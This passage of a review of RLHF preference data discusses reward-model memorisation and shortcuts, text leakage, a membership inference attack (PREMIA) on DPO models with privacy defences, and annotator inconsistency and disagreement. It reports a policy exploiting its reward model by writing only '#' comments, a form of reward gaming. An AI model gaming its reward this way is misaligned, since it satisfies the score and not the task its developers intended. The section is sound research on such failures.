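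This rule is reasonable within PRISM, since better models do write better answers on average. But it doesn't help when the same model wrote both answers, and the reward models did noticeably worse on those pairs. In RLHF every comparison is of this kind, because all the answers come from a single policy. Part of a reward model's held-out accuracy on PRISM could therefore come from a skill that RLHF never uses. The reward model could also reward a policy for imitating the style of a popular model.

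One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so this shortcut wasn't available. Memorisation there was high for users who had at most completed secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group, and treat it as an artefact of how the data was collected.

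The evidence for that reading is weaker than for the PRISM result. Almost everyone in the second wave had this level of education, so the data can't separate an effect of recruitment from a real difference in what these people preferred. When the researchers held out some users from the wave, others remained in the training data, so a rule about the whole group should have helped to predict the held-out users' choices, but those predictions were poor. It seems more likely that these users' choices were hard to predict and that the models memorised them one at a time.

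### Learning a rule and memorising its exceptions

Length and compliance showed the opposite pattern from strength of preference, mattering about twice as much for unseen comparisons as for seen ones. The reward models could usually predict an unseen label when the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise the label when the shorter or simpler answer had won. They also generalised easily to comparisons in which users preferred an answer that complied with a request, but had to memorise those in which users preferred a refusal, a disclaimer or, in PRISM, an answer in a language other than English.

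Flattery fit the pattern less neatly. On both datasets, the reward models were worse at predicting an unseen label when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question. They had to memorise those cases too, and the features related to flattery mattered little overall. One might expect reward models to favour such answers by default, since flattery is a common worry in RLHF.

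A second analysis did not use a preset list of features. Instead, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into a small number of recurring components, and had GPT-5 describe each component. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised comparisons tended to have short preferred answers, sometimes a single word. Long, neutral and compliant answers were common among comparisons that the models predicted well whether or not they had trained on them. Answers about divisive political topics fell in between. The same analysis found much less in Community Alignment, probably because answers from a single model differ in subtler ways.

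These results suggest how a shortcut can persist despite training examples that contradict it. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers are better, and is then trained on a question to which the annotator preferred the answer "Yes." It could lower its loss on that comparison by learning when brevity is appropriate, or by memorising that this particular "Yes" won. If it memorises the exception, its training accuracy improves, but it will still favour the longer answer to the next yes-or-no question.

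Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly. They used SHAP to explain the small neural network's predictions, and those predictions are only associated with what happens inside the reward models. The memorisation scores are also noisy because each comparison had only five held-out models. The reward models had 1 billion parameters and were trained with adapters. A smaller set of runs with 3-billion-parameter models gave strongly correlated scores and the same main features, but much larger models might still learn when a short answer is better.

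The study also doesn't show how memorisation grows with repetition. The researchers scored every model after three epochs to make memorisation visible. They continued five PRISM runs to ten epochs but did not compare memorisation scores between epochs. A reward model trained for one epoch might learn the same shortcuts but memorise fewer exceptions.

### Memorising the text

A policy can reproduce text it memorised from preference data, but a reward model can't because it outputs only a number. Such leakage matters when prompts contain personal details or when a developer has paid for answers that competitors would like to copy.

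Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, traced text through each stage of training. They used 6,554 short Python programs written by a language model, most of them about cryptography. For one part of the set, they tested whether a model would complete a program with the original code. They counted an example as memorised if at most about 10% of the completion differed from the original and a control model not trained on the data didn't produce a similar match. In the other part, they planted made-up file paths containing people's names and gave those examples positive labels.

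A model trained directly to reproduce the programs memorised 17.6% of the first part and completed 50% of the prompts in the second part with the planted paths. When the programs were used only to train a reward model, and a policy was then trained against it, the figures fell to 0.9% and zero. The reward model had learned the data well, giving high scores to programs with the planted paths and low scores to the others.

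They also trained on the same data with IPO, the variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two answers. Models with 2 and 7 billion parameters memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the first part. This is about twenty times as much as with RLHF, though the ratio is approximate because the RLHF and IPO experiments used different models. IPO's rate for whole lines of code was about as high as that of direct training, but the IPO models reproduced only 0.6% of the planted paths.

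RLHF removed only some of the text that a model had memorised earlier. Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Of 319 programs that a model memorised at this stage, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after RLHF. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the preferred answers before training a reward model on the same comparisons therefore loses much of the protection against memorisation.

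Counting near-exact copies may also miss a lot of memorisation. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. In one case it produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data with the same sum and answer but different wrong options. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity on a character-by-character measure, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.90, but 0.99 on a measure based on meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters undercounts this kind of memorisation at least tenfold.

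Their main experiment was on supervised fine-tuning, so the tenfold figure can't be assumed to hold for comparisons. A capable model might also write a common type of question without having seen the original, which is why Pappu and colleagues used a control model. Still, their 0.9% figure for RLHF covers only near copies and could have missed looser paraphrases.

### Why shortcuts pass through a reward model

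DPO and IPO train the policy on the recorded answers, so every update changes how likely the policy is to write those exact words. In RLHF, the policy can learn a recorded answer from the reward model's scores only if it first happens to write something similar.

The policy is very unlikely to reproduce a memorised passage of more than a few tokens. Suppose a line of code has 20 tokens, and the policy gives each correct token a 10% chance. The chance of writing the whole line is 1 in 10²⁰. The reward model may give that line an exceptionally high score because it has memorised the label, but the policy will almost certainly never write the line and receive that score.

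A shortcut is much easier to discover. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, and 30% of the policy's answers have them, a batch of a few hundred answers is enough to show the difference in score. Reinforcement learning then makes bullet points more common, which provides more high-scoring examples.

Pappu and colleagues saw this happen by accident when they trained a policy with a very weak KL penalty and it ended up writing nothing but "#", which starts a comment in Python. They think the likely reason is that comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the first part of the dataset, which had only positive labels, so the reward model came to associate comments with a high score. They then trained a reward model on only the part with the planted file paths, again with a weak penalty, and the policy still didn't reproduce the paths. The policy had picked up an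 accidental pattern that a single character could satisfy, but not specific text that the reward model scored highly.

### Detecting which comparisons a model trained on

A model can give away information about its training data without reciting it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a comparison tries to work out whether a model trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack called PREMIA for preference data. It asks how much more likely training has made each answer, and subtracts the figure for the rejected answer from the figure for the preferred one:

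attack score = π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)

As in the DPO loss, π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting model. A large score suggests that the comparison was in the training data. The researchers measured success by the probability that a comparison from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Random guessing would give 50%.

On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and 52% against the same model trained with RLHF. This comparison, which holds the model constant, supports the contrast that Pappu and colleagues found. The attack requires access to the starting model's probabilities, which is realistic for open models. It still succeeded 86–88% of the time when the researchers used a related model of a different size instead of the starting model.

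On film reviews, where the preferred answer was the more positive one, attack success against the DPO model fell to 56%. The model could tell the answers apart with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of an epoch, so memorising individual pairs would have helped it little. Feng and colleagues also show theoretically that attacks get easier when a model overfits more or the dataset is smaller. Both conditions are likely when a developer trains repeatedly on a small set of difficult human judgments.

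The attack's score depends on how strongly the policy favours the recorded winner, so it can detect a memorised label as well as memorised text. A successful attack therefore doesn't mean that the model can recite the answers. Like counterfactual memorisation, the attack depends on the difference between seen and unseen comparisons.

A model may reveal which comparisons it was trained on even if it saw them only once. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO for 100 steps on comparisons from HH-RLHF. The model appears to have seen most of them once, and a version of PREMIA succeeded 80% of the time. Stopping after one epoch may protect held-out accuracy, but it doesn't hide which comparisons the model used.

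### Protecting the comparisons

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by adding artificial comparisons in which the preferred answer withheld a made-up private identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. The attack's overall success rate fell to between 60% and 63%, but the test included the artificial comparisons, on which the attack did no better than chance. When they added the most artificial comparisons, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time on the original helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, about the same as before. Adding fewer gave some protection, though the test sets were too small to tell how much.

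Differential privacy formally limits how much any single record can change the result of training, by adding random noise. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested membership attacks on DPO models and found that private fine-tuning on the real comparisons did not protect them sufficiently. Training on synthetic comparisons generated under a privacy guarantee brought the attack close to random guessing, perhaps because the policy had no real comparisons to overfit.

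Standard differential privacy protects the prompt, both answers and the label. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that this adds more noise than necessary, because the text is often public or written by a model. The sensitive part may be the annotator's choice, since a preference between two answers about abortion, for example, could reveal their politics.

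Their method, PrivDPO, uses the fact that under the DPO loss, the text determines the line along which an update moves the policy's weights, while the label determines only the direction and distance. For example, if the policy currently gives answer A an 80% chance of beating answer B, a label favouring A moves the weights 0.2 units towards A, and a label favouring B moves them 0.8 units the other way along the same line. PrivDPO therefore randomises the direction and size of each update along that line while keeping the average update correct. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it consistently gave a better balance of privacy and quality than earlier methods.

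This kind of privacy limits what a model can reveal about one label. Like iterative data smoothing, it leaves widely shared habits in place.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A parameter ε sets the guarantee's strength, and its value adds up each time the model trains on the same label. With ε at 1, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing a label can become at most 73% certain of it. After three epochs at that setting, ε is 3 and the limit rises to 95%. To keep the limit at 73% over three epochs, the developer would have to cut ε to a third in each one, which means adding more noise to every update.

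## What do annotators' choices contain besides judgments of quality?

A label records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. The annotator may have chosen it for the reason the developer had in mind, or because of the wording of the instructions, the layout of the screen or an opinion formed a few seconds earlier. Researchers have looked for these other influences by identifying the features that preferred answers share and by asking the same people the same question twice.

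### What shapes a choice

Annotators answer different questions in different datasets. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", though they didn't expect much fact-checking. Zhang and colleagues told the Community Alignment annotators to follow their own opinions instead of a rubric. Both datasets list a preferred and a rejected answer, so merging them hides the difference in instructions.

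Even the wording of a question can change annotators' choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare behaviour in simple simulated tasks. By changing the question, the researchers moved people's choices towards whichever of three mathematical models of preference they were targeting. They recommend this as a way to make human feedback fit the training algorithm's assumptions. But a developer who doesn't think about the wording may also be steering annotators, without knowing in which direction.

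Recruitment and pay also matter. Bai and colleagues hired through two websites, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork. They found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task. But MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The choice of website also affects who does the work. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that annotators from MTurk and Prolific, another recruitment site, differed in age, politics and education.

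Some preferences may barely exist until annotators have to state them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each judge 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases. One praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that described Lucifer as a planet.

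The experiment shows that people can give confident reasons for a choice they never made, so an annotator's own explanation is weak evidence of what decided a label. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if they explicitly mentioned it. Some explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that people remembered it without noticing the switch.

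### What a dataset can measure and what annotators express

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that looks for the reasons in the data instead. They start by dividing the creation of a dataset into three stages:

P(prompt) × P(answer A, answer B | prompt) × P(label | prompt, answer A, answer B)

The second stage limits what we can learn from the third. For example, few answers express traditional values, so any preference for them stays hidden. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between paired answers the dataset's measurable preferences. The features that also predict which answer wins are its expressed preferences.

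Their method finds both without a list of features drawn up in advance:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract answer B's numbers from answer A's. Train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Verhoeven's group used to study memorisation, to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 possible features. A feature is positive if A has more of it, negative if B does and zero if it doesn't distinguish them.
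2. Show GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and ask it to describe the difference in words. Then have a smaller model apply that description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the model's verdicts correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
3. Estimate how well each feature predicts the label, while controlling for length:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

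The coefficient β shows how the feature affects the choice between answers of equal length. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a difference in win rate, which is answer A's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when answer B has more. A penalty of 31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other answer about 65%.

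The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them on new answers before paying anyone to judge the answers, and generate different ones if these don't vary in the right ways.

The features capture much of what a reward model can learn, though the share varies by dataset. On average across five datasets, a simple model using only these features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the method misses most of what decided the HH-RLHF labels. One possible reason is that the method uses the answers without the prompt, and whether an answer is good can depend on the question.

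The researchers also checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written. In 60% of cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random. Wu's results are a reason not to treat those explanations as the truth.

### The same feature can win in one dataset and lose in another

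Movva and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF, PRISM, LMArena, Community Alignment, votes on Reddit comments, a safety dataset from Peking University, and the preference data used to train Tulu 3, an open model. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in win rate.

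| Dataset | Features that helped an answer win | Features that made it lose |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); going along with a violent or illegal request (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
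| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31); avoiding sexual content (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Paragraphs instead of bullet points (−48); emphasising sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement (+10); informal language (+7) | – |

In most datasets, people preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF.

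The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. LMArena's voters usually chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused, while the HH-RLHF labels favour refusing. But the two groups answered different questions, so this conflict doesn't show that Anthropic's crowdworkers cared more about safety. LMArena's voters chose the answer they liked better. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to pick the more harmful reply when they were trying to provoke one, and its training data treats the other reply as preferred. The two groups might have agreed about which answer was more harmful if they had been asked the same question.

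PRISM and Community Alignment allow a better-controlled comparison, because both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's paired answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers, which came from one model and were varied on purpose, differed more in content.

As a side effect of that variety, answers that emphasised sustainability lost badly, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. For example, someone asking what to wear to a formal event got a reply about renting clothes to protect the environment. Annotators probably rejected such answers because they were irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where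 it is relevant.

All these effects are correlations. An answer with headings may also be better organised, and the regression controls only for length. This is less of a problem for predicting what a model will learn, because a reward model can pick up a correlation whether or not it reflects the annotator's reasons.

Movva and colleagues also found that preferences about formatting varied the most between annotators, by a wide margin. Annotators in Community Alignment generally disfavored paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them to lists.

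### Reversing a thousand labels

Once a method has linked an unwanted preference to particular comparisons, a developer can change the labels on those comparisons. Movva and colleagues tried this on two LMArena releases, which had roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. They ranked the comparisons by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

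Trained on the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety. A score that far below chance means it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After the researchers reversed 1,000 labels, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen group of labels can have a large effect. But it tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a policy would behave, and a safety score of 46.2% is still poor. The original labels weren't necessarily mistakes, either. Many voters probably preferred the answer that complied, and the researchers replaced that preference with one they considered safer. A developer may have good reason to do the same, but should treat it as a decision about values, not as noise removal.

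Reversing the same labels also changed LMArena's Elo ranking. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's original position had therefore depended partly on how often it refused.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Some annotators have consistent preferences, such as always choosing bullet points. But if an annotator would choose differently next week, a single label may be weak evidence of what they want.

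*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first rated one answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better".

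With only 75 repeats, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", which seems to have counted as a failure to agree, so not every change was a reversal. Agreement also depends on the pairs being compared. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other slightly more often than these participants agreed with themselves, presumably because the contractors' comparisons were easier.

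A rate of 68% is also less alarming than it looks. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of choosing answer A each time they see a pair. The chance that two choices match is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

This is the kind of variation that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and each label carries useful information. But the same rate would result if people had firm preferences about 36% of pairs and flipped a coin for the rest:

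0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

In that case, most labels carry no information at all. Asking each question twice can't distinguish the two possibilities.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often choose at random or make up an opinion on the spot, especially on questions about values. They draw on a long line of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work found that people form many preferences only when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment.

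To look for this in preference data, the researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. They found 683, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same prompt and the same answer. The researchers also report that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from matching prompts but not answers, so it may include pairs where the annotator sensibly gave different scores to different answers.

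The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to an answer that avoided judging whether Kanye was a good role model. Such an answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

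Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as mistakes and one as a real but unsettled view. These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores, the proportions don't show how common each type is in PRISM. Participants also couldn't see the number on the slider, which might explain a gap of 15 points but not a swing from 10 to 100.

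Other kinds of judgment can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again much later, with the answers in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning. People can apply their own standard consistently while disagreeing about what it should be, so asking the same person twice won't detect every problem with a label.

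### Does removing inconsistent annotators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

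The average ratings for the reactor prompts were also 15 points apart, so many annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were almost equal, but 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. That looks more like instability, since the changes in wording raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

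In one study, filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. If both halves had the same views and differed only in random error, there would be no such gap.

What the researchers measured here was not whether people repeated their answers, however. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

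inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ expected variance in a random group of that person's ratings

A low value means that someone gave unusually similar ratings to the prompts within a theme. Someone who rates every question about self-harm at 95 will look more consistent than someone who rates a request for safety advice low and a request for methods high, though the second person may be reading more carefully. This could explain part of why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings.

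The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. With only five votes, changing the pool can flip the verdict on any prompt that divides people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

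### Hard questions or careless people?

Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that annotators' inconsistency depends more on the question than on the person, although their measure of it is imperfect. After adjusting for annotators' characteristics, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in inconsistency, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted very little. The researchers found no separate group of annotators who were inconsistent about almost everything, though such a group should exist if carelessness were the main cause. They also report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

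Carelessness still plays some part. A PRISM participant scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt first 47 and later 1, so they probably hadn't read it the first time. Annotators may also give unstable answers to easy questions because they have no real preference, as when they compare two greetings, which few people have strong views about.

These causes call for different responses. Removing careless annotators helps, but removing people because they waver on hard questions discards honest labels and leaves the questions just as hard. Collecting several labels for a difficult pair would show how evenly people split on it. When neither response is preferable, the annotator needs an option to say so.

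Some developers avoid the problem by discarding slight preferences. Anthropic discarded the weakest ones, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 comparisons in which participants had called one answer much better. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the close calls, so high accuracy on the remaining comparisons doesn't show that a model can judge close ones.

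Most widely used preference datasets contain too few repeated comparisons to measure any of this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. The repeats could also help show whether labelling for a long time changes an annotator's preferences, which Lambert lists as an open question.

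### When a few people supply most of the labels

An annotator's habits matter more the larger their share of the data. About 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the early HH-RLHF data, around 4% of it each. In Community Alignment, which had 3,603 annotators, the median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, about 0.03% of the total. MultiPref lies in between, with 227 people supplying an average of 184 labels each, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

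The standard test for dependence on individual annotators comes from older work on language datasets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. In one of them, CommonsenseQA, five people had written about 70% of the examples. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model of that period, and found that adding the writer's identity to each example raised its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. BERT could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone.

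Researchers split three datasets so that nobody who had written a test example had also written a training example. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

To check whether accuracy dropped because the new writers' questions were harder, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's examples into the training set, removing others to keep its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the most productive writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few more examples should have made little difference if the questions were simply hard, so the model had lacked information about the writers. Accuracy hardly changed on the third dataset, MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

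Preference annotators usually write less of the data, because a model supplies the answers. But in HH-RLHF they wrote the prompts, so a reward model could in principle recognise a prolific worker's style and learn that person's tastes. The effect seems smaller in preference data than in OpenBookQA. InstructGPT's reward models were only about 3 points less accurate at predicting the choices of new annotators than those of annotators who had supplied training labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* splits its data by annotator, as Verhoeven's group did.

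Splitting the data by annotator can't reveal a habit that both groups share, and neither can the test in which Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half. Recruiting more people through the same website, with the same instructions and screen, may not help either.

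## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

Sometimes one annotator is wrong, but often neither is. They may have read a vague request differently, found the answers about equally good, or wanted different things from an answer. The usual reward model treats all these cases alike, and a policy trained on its scores almost always gives the kind of answer the larger group prefers. Several labels per comparison help to separate the causes, but whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on whose judgment the developer wanted.

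### How often annotators agree

Two people comparing the same answers typically agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they clicked at random. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues measured 77.3% in a separate group who had supplied no training data. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

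Many papers report a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both answers are equally likely to win, two raters will agree 50% of the time by chance. Correcting for this, an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45, and 56% gives 0.12. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and reached 0.52 on a related measure, which counts as moderate agreement.

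These figures depend on the pairs as much as on the people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, and sometimes did the task themselves. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from missed details or different readings of the task, although discussion can also lead people to adopt a colleague's taste.

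How often annotators agree also depends on what they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, so some of the conflict was probably over how to weigh the two. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, since two annotators who both favor longer responses will agree with each other.

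### Why they disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only in combined form. They counted a comparison as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. They then read samples of the divided comparisons and sorted them by cause. The table shows the main causes, and a comparison could have more than one.

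| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One vague prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request.

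The study shows that people often have sensible grounds for disagreeing, but it provides weaker evidence that those grounds determined their labels. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a careless click can easily look like a preference about length. The list also has no category for annotator error. The closest category is for mistakes in an answer, which one annotator may have missed or minded less.

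Later work gives some reason to doubt that inattention is the main cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers before choosing. Those who read less of an answer were no more likely to disagree with others. Disagreement was associated with longer reading paths that looped back through the text, which looks more like hesitation over a close call. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also repeatedly found pairs on which trained annotators with a detailed protocol could not confidently name the better answer.

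A forced choice hides cases in which both answers are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could date from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

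The 79% figure is less informative than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study is more persuasive about what is lost by picking a single winner. The answers labelled A won on 57 prompts and those labelled C on 14, yet majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. Ties are common with three judges, so much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke them.

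Values also differ between groups, though people within a group often disagree too. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 within each gender, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, so knowing every annotator's gender would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

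*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) allows annotators to differ over how much worse the rejected answer is, but defines labels that contradict the recorded preference as errors. This rule is easy to apply, but it would count one side as wrong whenever MultiPref annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

### One score for a divided population

Suppose 60% of people want brief answers, 40% want long ones, and length decides every comparison. A Bradley–Terry reward model can describe this population with a score gap of 0.41 in favour of brief answers.

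Policy training can then make the minority's preferred answers rare. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a brief answer by exp(0.41/β). If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy writes a brief answer 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimal policy.

Raising β to 1 would make the policy match the population, with 60% brief answers, but it would satisfy fewer users. A random user would have a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of getting the length they wanted, compared with 60% if every answer were brief. People who want long answers need a model that asks what they like or learns it from the conversation. Matching the population makes more sense when the model's answers should reflect the range of public opinion. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs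 and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), there have been few published attempts to train a model this way.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

The reward model in this example is given the answers but not which kind of person chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, mood or the criterion they were applying.

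"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that when preferences depend on hidden context, such as who the annotator is, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that training can set each answer's score independently. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

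With two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. With three, it may not be. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a brief answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40% prefer medium, then long, then brief. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, medium wins with an average of 1.4 points to brief's 1.2, even though most annotators prefer brief.

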